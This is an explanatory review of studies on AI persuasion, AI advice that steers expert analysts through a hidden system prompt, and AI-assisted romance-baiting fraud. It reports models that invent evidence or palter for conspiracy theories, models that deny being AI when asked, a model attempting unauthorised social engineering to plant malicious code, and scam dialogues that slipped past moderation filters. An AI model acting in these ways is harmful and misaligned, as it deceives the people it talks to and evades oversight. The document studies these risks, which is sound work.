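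Nobody knows exactly why making more claims is more persuasive. The claims may add up, or make it more likely that one of them matters to the listener, or make the case look strong. Persuading people this way doesn't seem to take much insight into them, which fits the weak results for personalisation. In the most realistic test in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 succeeded 66% of the time and human persuaders 45%. The model gave people a lot of information, whether or not they already had it. The same approach failed against a computer program that would change its answer only if given the specific facts it needed.

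Persuasion doesn't seem to depend on the authority of AI either. Waldron describes a study in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories even when they thought it was a human expert.

Some features of the contest favoured the AI. The human persuaders had to type, although many canvassers and debaters are used to speaking. They could not paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for a reply, so they were probably slower than a campaigner would be in practice. They were also talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do better than any of them.

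In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically about ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is consistent with zero. A single conversation with an AI can therefore have a small effect that lasts most of a year. No one has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

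These results may understate what AI can do today. The strongest models in the contest included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and developers have since released more capable ones. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

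### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both what people thought and what they did, because people can agree with a cause without acting on it, or sign something just to be obliging. UK adults talked for about seven minutes to a model instructed to get them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The petitions covered subjects such as facial recognition, the treatment of pigs and the voting system. To sign, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

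In the first experiment, with 8,000 people in September 2025, the conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. In the second, with 9,950 people in March 2026, the rise was 19.7 points. The second experiment used different prompts and some different petitions, so the larger rise may not mean that AI improved over those six months.

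The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18, also consistent with chance. How much people said they had learned was closely related to how far their opinions moved, but had no clear relationship with whether they signed.

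The correlation compares strategies, not people, so it doesn't show that those who changed their minds were no more likely to sign. Eight strategies are also very few for a correlation, especially when their effects on signing were so similar. The results for individual strategies are more useful. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, which rose by 16.2 percentage points (pp). Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act produced a rise of 21.2 pp, and leading them through a series of growing commitments produced 20.6 pp. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7 pp. Facts still got a lot of people to sign, but without the advantage over other approaches that they have in changing opinions.

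The AI changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Much of the AI's effect was therefore closer to mobilisation, as when a campaign gets its own supporters to vote. That is less alarming than changing people's minds against their inclinations, but it could still matter a great deal in a close election. A study that measured only opinions could also miss an AI's influence on people who already agree with it.

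The same conversations affected donations, though less strongly. In the first experiment, people gave about 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. But the chatbot had been trying to get a signature, and asking directly for money worked much better.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human fundraisers in a study with Save the Children. The fundraisers were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give away any part of it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to explain in concrete terms what an individual donation achieves. Compared with a neutral conversation, it raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points, about a third as much. More people donated after talking to the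 AI, and those who donated gave more.

Concrete information about what a donation would do evidently worked here, whereas the weakest petition strategy had given people facts about the problem itself. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, including empathy, so it is hard to say which part of its approach made the difference.

The stakes were low because participants were giving away money the researchers had just given them, and they were also being paid to stay in the conversation. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI did not give a measurably larger share of it than the others. A short-lived effect may still be enough for a charity that needs one donation or a fraudster who needs one bank transfer.

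### Does the truth have an advantage?

If AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, it might be much better at arguing for true claims than false ones, because true claims have more good evidence behind them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this idea in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for or against it. In three of the experiments, the AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

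On average, GPT-4o was about as effective at persuading people to believe a conspiracy theory as at persuading them to doubt it. In the first experiment, a version without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version, with OpenAI's safeguards, raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where its instructions told it to. After GPT-4o gave one participant invented evidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, that person's confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99%.

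People are poor at noticing false claims during a chat, when they can't stop to check a dozen of them. In the contest with expert persuaders, participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made.

Costello and colleagues did find two ways in which arguing against a theory had more effect than arguing for it. First, it was more likely to change someone's mind by a very large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Second, it had more effect on what people were willing to say in public. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against the theory cut the share who would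 post in its favour by 23.9 pp. Arguing for it raised that share by at most about 9 pp, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically clear. This suggests that people are more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe.

People did not lose trust in AI after it misled them. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people it had misled, and by 0.37 among people it had argued out of a theory. The misled group also found its arguments stronger and felt they had heard more new information. The gap in trust is small and uncertain. It fell just short of statistical significance in the second experiment, and a pooled analysis of all four experiments found a slight difference in the opposite direction. One likely reason for any gap is that participants had chosen theories they half believed, so an AI promoting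 a theory was partly agreeing with them, and agreement raises trust.

People who trusted AI more at the outset changed their beliefs more readily in both directions, while people who used AI often were harder to persuade. Trust in AI therefore helped people who were given accurate arguments and hurt people who were given false ones.

A quick correction worked very well. After the experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot went through the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The person who had become almost certain about the chemicals ended up at 10%. But the conditions were ideal, because the correction came within minutes from a chatbot that had been given the full transcript and told what the first one was instructed to do. An operator trying to mislead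 people would not arrange such a correction.

In the third experiment, it also helped to tell GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but the amount it raised belief fell to 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, GPT-4o didn't really try, and often ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did try, it was much less effective than before.

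This may seem to conflict with the British finding that invented facts don't make arguments more persuasive. A plausible explanation is that most political positions have plenty of true evidence in their favour, so a model can argue for either side without making anything up, whereas there is much less true evidence to support a false conspiracy theory.

The accurate version of GPT-4o still raised belief in the theories, even though only 5.9% of its claims in favour of them were clearly false. It misled people by what psychologists call paltering, which means creating a false impression with true statements. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch a model that, for example, stresses a suspicious detail and leaves out its innocent explanation.

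A dishonest operator could also leave the instruction out, because it sits in the system prompt. To protect people from such an operator, developers would have to train the restraint into the model itself. The fourth experiment, which used four leading models with their normal safeguards, shows that this is possible but far from standard. When told to promote the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. About 41% of Claude's claims in favour of the theories were false, as were more than 80% of those made by Grok and Gemini. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory or refused to take part, and belief among the people it talked to fell by 14 points.

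## Do experts keep their own judgement when an AI advises them?

Most of the people in these persuasion experiments were members of the public discussing subjects outside their work. Research on older machines gives some reason to doubt that professionals are harder to influence, even though they know more about their own field and are paid to reach their own conclusions. One concern is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output even when your own judgement points the other way. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without tumour-detection software. The six most skilled readers got worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used it.

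Experts can also rely too little on AI. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with a diagnostic tool that performed better than two-thirds of radiologists. Access to the tool's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, and they often overrode its confident predictions.

Researchers can count the mistakes in studies like these because a patient either has cancer or does not, but many professional decisions have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) explains that people usually assume an AI can do the calculations while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

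### A coin flip behind the advice

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), tested this assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. 新智元's detailed Chinese account of the trial, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), reports that all of them had passed a knowledge test and that 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. Nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

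The analysts were asked to advise a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for a subsidised advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to offer it to every farm or close it down. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth keeping, but the board had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs.

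One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Suppose the advisers tell farmers to use more fertiliser, and harvests rise by 6% while costs rise by 5% (these numbers are invented). Yield per hectare rises by 6%, which easily passes the board's test, but yield per dollar spent rises by only about 1%, which fails it. Both measures are reasonable, since a cooperative might be short of land or money, but they lead to opposite recommendations.

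For each analyst and each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. A hidden system prompt told the agent to treat that option as its own view, raise it at the right moment and make the strongest case the data allowed. The agent was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide awkward results, and it could change its mind if the evidence was clearly against that option. The table shows the options and how often analysts chose the one their agent favoured. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) also sets out the options.

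| Decision | The two options | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By how their results changed over time, or by their results at one level, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled in the service, or the full membership | 81% |

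Across the four decisions, analysts went with the agent 86% of the time, but they would have matched it 50% of the time by chance. A better measure of the agent's influence is that analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (margin of error 60 to 83). The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registering a plan early stops researchers from picking the analysis with the most striking result, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

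### Changing a mind and filling a gap

In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before hearing the agent's. Analysts changed their choice in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. 新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for changing two decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

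The analyst who gave that reply may have been persuaded, or may have just wanted to get on with the job. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave both possibilities open. An analyst who was only complying might have defended the original plan if a colleague had asked about it the next day.

In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about the alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, an effect that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, in which the first figure or proposal people hear pulls their later judgements towards it. A colleague who speaks first can have the same effect. The trial had no group with a human adviser, so it doesn't show whether an AI influences analysts' judgements more than a confident colleague would.

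IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that analysts' research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured closing it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 percentage points. If the agent's preference made no difference, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Analysts also seemed 23 percentage points more likely to contradict their own estimate when the agent leaned that way, but the evidence for this was even weaker.

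The researchers think this is because little was left to decide by then. The analysts had an estimate, which either passed the board's test or didn't, and the agent had already influenced the choices that produced it. The researchers also used only the coin flips for the four earlier decisions to predict whether people would recommend expansion or closure. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, so the 82% is less certain than the main result. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means a manager who checked only whether the recommendation followed from the estimate would have missed most of the agent's influence.

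### Did the analysts notice?

Afterwards the analysts explained each choice without access to the chat. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, concludes that the analysts were presenting Claude's analysis as their own "apparently completely unconsciously".

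The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the questionnaire asked why people had chosen one option over the other, not where their reasons came from. An analyst who learned from the agent that land was the cooperative's scarcest resource could sensibly write "because land is scarce" without mentioning the agent. They might have named the agent if someone had asked where the idea came from. And only 52% felt the recommendation was more theirs.

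Still, several results suggest that people misjudged how much they had been influenced. Analysts who followed the AI agent on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendation as those who resisted at least once, with average ratings of 71 and 73 out of 100. Six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that the AI agent's preferences had been assigned. In an older experiment without AI, described by The Transmitter, a manipulated asking price swayed experienced estate agents as much as students. The students admitted it, while the estate agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

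The analysts' written explanations did not show the agent's part in the work, whatever the analysts knew about it. Turner, who writes about data analysis, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals only part of its influence.

### When it makes sense to defer

Another 11 analysts did the same job without AI. Six of them (55%) made serious errors in method or code, against three of the 50 (6%) who used the agent. The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. But they had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or in how they worked. The group was also so small that one or two more or fewer people making errors would change its error rate a lot. The comparison suggests that the agent was useful but doesn't show how useful. If it prevented even a fraction of those errors, a cooperative might well accept its having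 some influence over judgement calls, because a serious coding error can make the whole estimate worthless.

Following the agent wasn't a mistake in the usual sense either. Both options were defensible, the arguments were honest, and the analysts were new to farming. They could not have known that a coin flip had picked the agent's side, and would reasonably have assumed that its advice was based on some thought. A junior analyst who took the same advice from a senior colleague would seem sensible.

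Analysts had more reason to defer to the agent on some of these decisions than on others. How to compare farms is largely a technical question. Farms that sign up for advice may have been better run to begin with, and an AI that knows the statistical literature can help an analyst allow for that. Whether a large farm should count for more than a small one depends on what the cooperative is for, and neither the analyst nor the agent had special authority on that. A careful analyst would ask the board or report both answers. Yet agreement with the agent was slightly higher on weighting and on what to measure than on the other two decisions, though the gap was only about five people and could be due to chance.

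The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and many participants never asked. Turner suggests that people about to sign an analysis check whether they can explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. An analyst who has heard only the case for one option will struggle to explain how the others might change the conclusion.

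A coin flip decided the agent's side in the trial, but in ordinary work that would depend on the model's training and the operator's system prompt. A firm selling the advisory service could tell an agent to prefer whichever measures made the service look good. The agent could comply by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, and there would be no error in the code.

Human analysts have biases too. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) note in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that independent teams testing the same hypothesis on the same data regularly reach conflicting conclusions. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites evidence that, in a large study of immigration and support for social policy, researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their results differed. In the paper's own test, giving two AI agents an anti-immigration belief did not detectably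 change their average estimates. An agent that only has an opinion in its instructions may therefore behave quite differently from one told to argue for a particular choice, as Claude Code was in Anthropic's trial.

That instruction probably made the agent pushier than usual, though the agent would not have been neutral without it. With no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so many analysts using one model could end up favouring the same options. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. Someone who had spent years working with farms might have challenged the agent more, and in a real job an analyst could have asked the board what it meant by productivity.

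### Personal advice

People also ask AI about their own lives. According to University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, Anthropic analysed a million conversations with Claude and found that people sought personal advice in about 6% of them. Of those conversations, 27% were about health and wellness and 26% about careers.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for AISI with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. The advice rarely broke safety guidelines, according to an automated check, but it did not improve people's well-being.

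The 75% is a looser measure of influence than the analysts' 86% because it relies on what people said they did, and some of them may have been planning to do it anyway. Someone who already meant to see a doctor about a bad knee could truthfully report having followed GPT-4o's advice to see one. Random assignment was not used to separate the AI's effect from the person's own inclination. The lack of benefit is also hard to interpret, since sensible career advice may take longer than a few weeks to help. The trial does establish that people's readiness to act on advice is poor evidence that the advice is helping them.

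Advice from an AI does not always change behaviour, even when people like it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money. The AI had instructions to stay on topic and discuss the decision, but was not given a side to argue. In the Save the Children experiment, by contrast, the AI was trying to raise money, and donations rose substantially. The two studies differed in other ways too, but an AI with a goal may well have more effect on people than one that only helps them think.

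The quality of the argument also matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues, who varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and found that people seldom took advice that came with bad reasons. The cooperative's analysts had no bad reasons to alert them, because their agent gave good reasons for whichever side it was assigned by coin flip.

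## What can fraudsters do with AI that wins trust?

Fraudsters choose their AI's aims, unlike in Anthropic's trial, where a coin flip set the agent's preferences and nobody lost money by following them. The fraud that depends most on conversation is probably the romance-baiting scam, in which criminals send victims friendly messages for weeks before proposing a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines how these criminals work, what they already use AI for, and whether an AI could befriend the victims.

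### Inside a scam compound

Many romance-baiting scams come from compounds in South-East Asia, where criminal syndicates force trafficked people to text strangers. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers, who also spoke to five victims, divide the scam into three stages: Hook, Line and Sinker.

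In the Hook stage, workers contact large numbers of people and see who answers. They may, for example, send a text that seems to have reached the wrong number. A Malaysian survivor said that workers had to learn a person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue, and workers dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept raising doubts.

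In the Line stage, the worker becomes part of the victim's daily life by sending frequent personal messages, sharing the victim's interests and telling an invented life story that includes successful investments. One survivor posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Most men wouldn't ask much about her work, and she seemed too well off to want their money.

Once the victim trusts this person, senior staff take over for the Sinker stage. They bring the victim onto a fake investment platform, which costs little to set up (one trafficked worker had heard that a copy sold online for just over $200). The platform shows impressive profits, and the scammers often let the victim withdraw a small sum. They then press the victim to invest more, and if the victim tries to withdraw a large amount, they invent fees and freeze the account.

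The small withdrawal works because a careful person would look for that kind of evidence. O'Neill trusts the shop that takes back her socks, and a platform that pays out on request seems to pass a similar test. But scammers can afford to pay out $100 if they expect to take $50,000 later.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the Hook and Line stages, where their main job was texting. The remaining 13% handled the Sinker stage, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues sometimes apply the 87% figure to scam labour in general. One division is limited evidence for that, although insiders from other compounds also said that low-level workers always did the first two stages.

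These stages suit automation because the work is nearly all text and much of it follows a script. "We just had to copy and paste", the Malaysian survivor said. Workers must also hand victims over once they have won their trust, so a syndicate could replace the workers who handle the stages before the handover without changing the rest of the business. A chatbot also needs no dormitory or guards, so the police would have less to raid.

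### What the scammers already use

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in rough drafts and asked it to rewrite them in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional. They also had it translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French, or gave it a victim's chat history and asked for a reply. Face-swapping software was another routine tool, which they used for occasional short video calls.

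Fewer than 35% of the 34 described more ambitious experiments, such as having AI write opening messages or letting one worker chat with several victims at once. Nobody reported an AI that ran the whole Line stage, let alone a complete scam. Cost was the main obstacle, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI access. The syndicates also wanted their best people for the Sinker stage, when one mistake could waste weeks of work.

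The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, so the 34 are not a random sample of the industry. Still, such a uniform answer suggests that ChatGPT had become a routine work tool in the compounds these people knew. It made forced workers more productive without replacing them.

Gressel and colleagues think full automation is inevitable because AI is getting cheaper and police pressure makes large compounds riskier to run. They may be right, but syndicates that pay their workers little or nothing have less reason to automate than most employers. The interviews ended in 2025, and the cost of AI relative to workers may have changed since then.

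### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could build the trust itself by asking 22 volunteers to text two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online. One stranger was a person and the other was an AI posing as one. Both tried to build a platonic friendship, and on the last day both asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for joining a fake investment platform.

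The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human on a score that combined several trust questionnaires. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust and in how connected people felt. Its lead on reliability was weaker and could have been due to chance. 46% of people complied with the AI's request about the app, compared with 18% for the human's.

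Volunteers also sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages. One called its company "almost addictive". Another suspected they were talking to an AI because the answers were so caring. When they asked, the AI said it was typing between work projects, and they accepted the explanation. That volunteer said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it. Gressel and colleagues put this down to hindsight, since people who learn of a deception often reinterpret oddities they had explained away. The question was also easy, because the volunteers could compare two partners and knew that exactly one was an AI, whereas a victim with one new friend can't make that comparison.

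The compliance figures come from only 22 volunteers, so 46% is about ten people and 18% is four. How likely luck is to produce a gap of six depends on how many people installed both apps. If everyone who installed the app the human requested also installed the one the AI requested, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, the chance would be about 18%, and the result would be weak evidence.

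The human and the AI also recommended different apps, each with its own pretext. The human's was a puzzle app and the AI's a productivity app, so some volunteers may have had more use for the AI's. Both apps were free, and agreeing to try one is much less risky than sending a stranger your savings. The researchers say that their figures do not predict financial losses.

The human partners were not scammers either. They had six hours of training over two days and texted as part of their regular university work. A worker in a scam compound may have months of practice and faces violence for missing a quota. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably have done better than these partners. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites the 46% and 18% as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at winning trust and compliance, but the experiment shows only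 that AI outperformed these beginners.

Another ten people, nearly a third of the 32 who enrolled, started the main study but withdrew, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest. Those who stayed may have been unusually happy to text strangers, and real targets don't have to chat for 15 minutes a day. These differences don't explain why the volunteers preferred the AI, because each volunteer texted both partners, but they make the 46% a poor guide to how the public would respond.

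The AI ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and partly on GPT-4o, both of which are now old. Newer models might be more convincing, or might refuse more often to pose as a person. Even with these limits, the trial makes it plausible that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week with educated people who aren't expecting one. A syndicate would have reason to use an AI that was nearly as good as its workers and cost less.

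### Why filters missed the scam

Chatbot companies can use automatic filters to catch harmful messages. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They could not ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues, each covering seven days of the Hook and Line stages. Three specialists in these scams checked 40% of the dialogues.

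OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, and the other two filters flagged 2% or less. But the researchers read the flagged messages and found that every alarm was a mistake, so they report a detection rate of 0%. In one case, the tool had classed an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

OpenAI's and Google's tools mainly check for abusive language, and they also missed the tax and e-commerce scams in the test. Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the e-commerce scams, which contained threats or pressure to send money. The romance-baiting dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, and up to that point there may be nothing wrong with any single message. Gressel and colleagues suggest tracking how the whole conversation develops instead, for example when rapid intimacy leads to talk of investments.

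An AI wrote the dialogues, so the exact rates may not carry over to real chats. But real chats are probably hard to filter too, since a filter that blocked warm messages from new friends would also block many honest people.

Asking the AI directly didn't help either. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 play the experiment's AI character and asked each model questions such as "Are you a bot?" 100 times. None ever disclosed that it was an AI.

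### What cheaper conversation changes

A fraudster makes money on average if the chance of success multiplied by the takings is greater than the cost of the approach. The table uses invented numbers to show, for different costs, how often a fraudster must succeed to break even if a successful scam brings in $5,000, and how small a theft would be worth attempting if 2% of approaches succeeded.

| Cost of one approach | Success rate needed to break even on $5,000 | Takings needed to break even at 2% success |
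|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2%, or 1 in 50 | $5,000 |
| $10 | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 | $500 |
| $1 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 | $50 |

If AI cut the cost of each attempt from $100 to $1, a scam that takes $5,000 from each victim would break even with one success in 5,000 attempts. Fraudsters could also afford to pursue people they now give up on, including those with little money to steal and those who take a lot of convincing.

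Nobody knows, though, whether AI would cut the cost that much. According to the insiders, AI would have raised it, because the people it would have replaced cost less than AI would have.

Other costs would remain even if conversation were free. Gressel and colleagues found that a fake profile with identity documents often cost $70 to $100. If a $100 profile reached 100 people before the platform closed it, it would add $1 to each approach, doubling the cost in the bottom row and raising the break-even rate to 0.04%. Senior staff could handle only a limited number of victims at the Sinker stage, so a syndicate that automated the first two stages might soon win the trust of more people than it could defraud. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators, so the risk of arrest adds little.

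The success rate would probably fall as messages multiply. If one syndicate can send 100 times as many, so can its rivals, and people who get a dozen friendly wrong-number messages a week will probably stop answering them. Banks that block suspicious payments also reduce what fraudsters take. A hundredfold fall in cost is therefore unlikely to produce a hundred times as much fraud.

Cheap AI would make the most difference to smaller thefts, which have not been worth weeks of a worker's time. Large thefts were already profitable with human labour. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 61,559 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $7.228 billion, or about $117,000 per complaint. At that level, a fraudster who spends $100 on approaching each target breaks even by succeeding with fewer than one in 1,000.

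### Getting people to reveal things

The Hook stage depends on learning about someone quickly, and AI seems good at this. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots designed to extract personal information got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it, though this was the largest effect and not the typical one.

AISI has studied a harder version of the task, a guessing game in which people try to hide personal details. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which brings together two years of AISI's research, reports that people guessed correctly 53% of the time, the best frontier models about 57%, and open models with extra training 74%.

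The frontier models did only slightly better than people. The result for open models matters more for fraud, because anyone can download one, train it further and run it on their own computers, where no AI company can see how it is used. A model that is wrong a quarter of the time would still be useful to a scammer, who can follow up a wrong guess with another question.

In an earlier set of games with 16,000 people, players had an incentive to withhold information if they were talking to an AI. Based on those results, Gausen called AI "superhuman" at extracting secrets. In the guessing game, that description fits the specially trained models much better than the ordinary ones.

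Fraudsters may also want access rather than money. AISI notes reports that state-linked groups have used AI to create false identities and get IT jobs at Western companies. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, a model used social engineering without authorisation, trying to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

### Borrowing someone else's voice

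A fraudster who clones someone's voice or face can exploit the trust a victim already has in that person, whereas romance-baiting scammers have to build trust from nothing.

In January 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee authorised transfers of about HK$200 million ($25.6 million). According to Ashraf, the fraud began with an email and continued by text message after the call.

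The faces and voices on the call were pre-recorded, so the fraud probably needed little skill at conversation. It relied on familiar people, a senior person's authority and a request for secrecy. Ashraf argues that interrupting the call to check who was on it would have seemed unprofessional. Looking and listening more carefully might not have helped. Ashraf cites a review of studies in which people identified deepfakes correctly only about 55.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

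The employee may have judged these colleagues well, as O'Neill advises, and had good reason to trust them, but was wrong about who was on the call.

Fraudsters also clone the voices of relatives. In what the FBI calls a "distress" scam, the victim hears what sounds like a grandchild or other loved one in an emergency and sends money. Americans reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, about a fifth of what the Hong Kong company lost in one case. The reported total is certainly too low, since some victims never find out that the voice was fake and others are too embarrassed to report it. Still, the reported losses don't suggest that voice cloning is yet a large part of fraud.

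### How much fraud is due to AI?

The FBI received just over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% on the year before. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion of this. The FBI put losses to investment scams at $8.6 billion, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, put them at $7.9 billion (AARP, 2026). These two figures should not be added together, because many victims may have reported to both agencies.

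The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The table compares these losses with all reported losses for the most relevant kinds of fraud. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as someone such as a chief executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

| Kind of fraud | All losses in 2025 | Losses with a reported link to AI | AI-linked share |
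|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Most romance-baiting losses probably appear under investment and not under romance, because the victim's money goes into a fake investment.

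AI was almost certainly involved in more than 4.3% of losses, because the FBI says many victims don't realise the part it may have played. Someone who spent two months texting a worker in Myanmar would have no way of knowing that ChatGPT had translated the messages. The FBI says that organised criminals in South-East Asia carry out most cryptocurrency investment fraud, using trafficked workers. All 34 insiders described daily use of AI in this kind of operation. If their experience was typical, AI was involved in a large part of that $7.2 billion.

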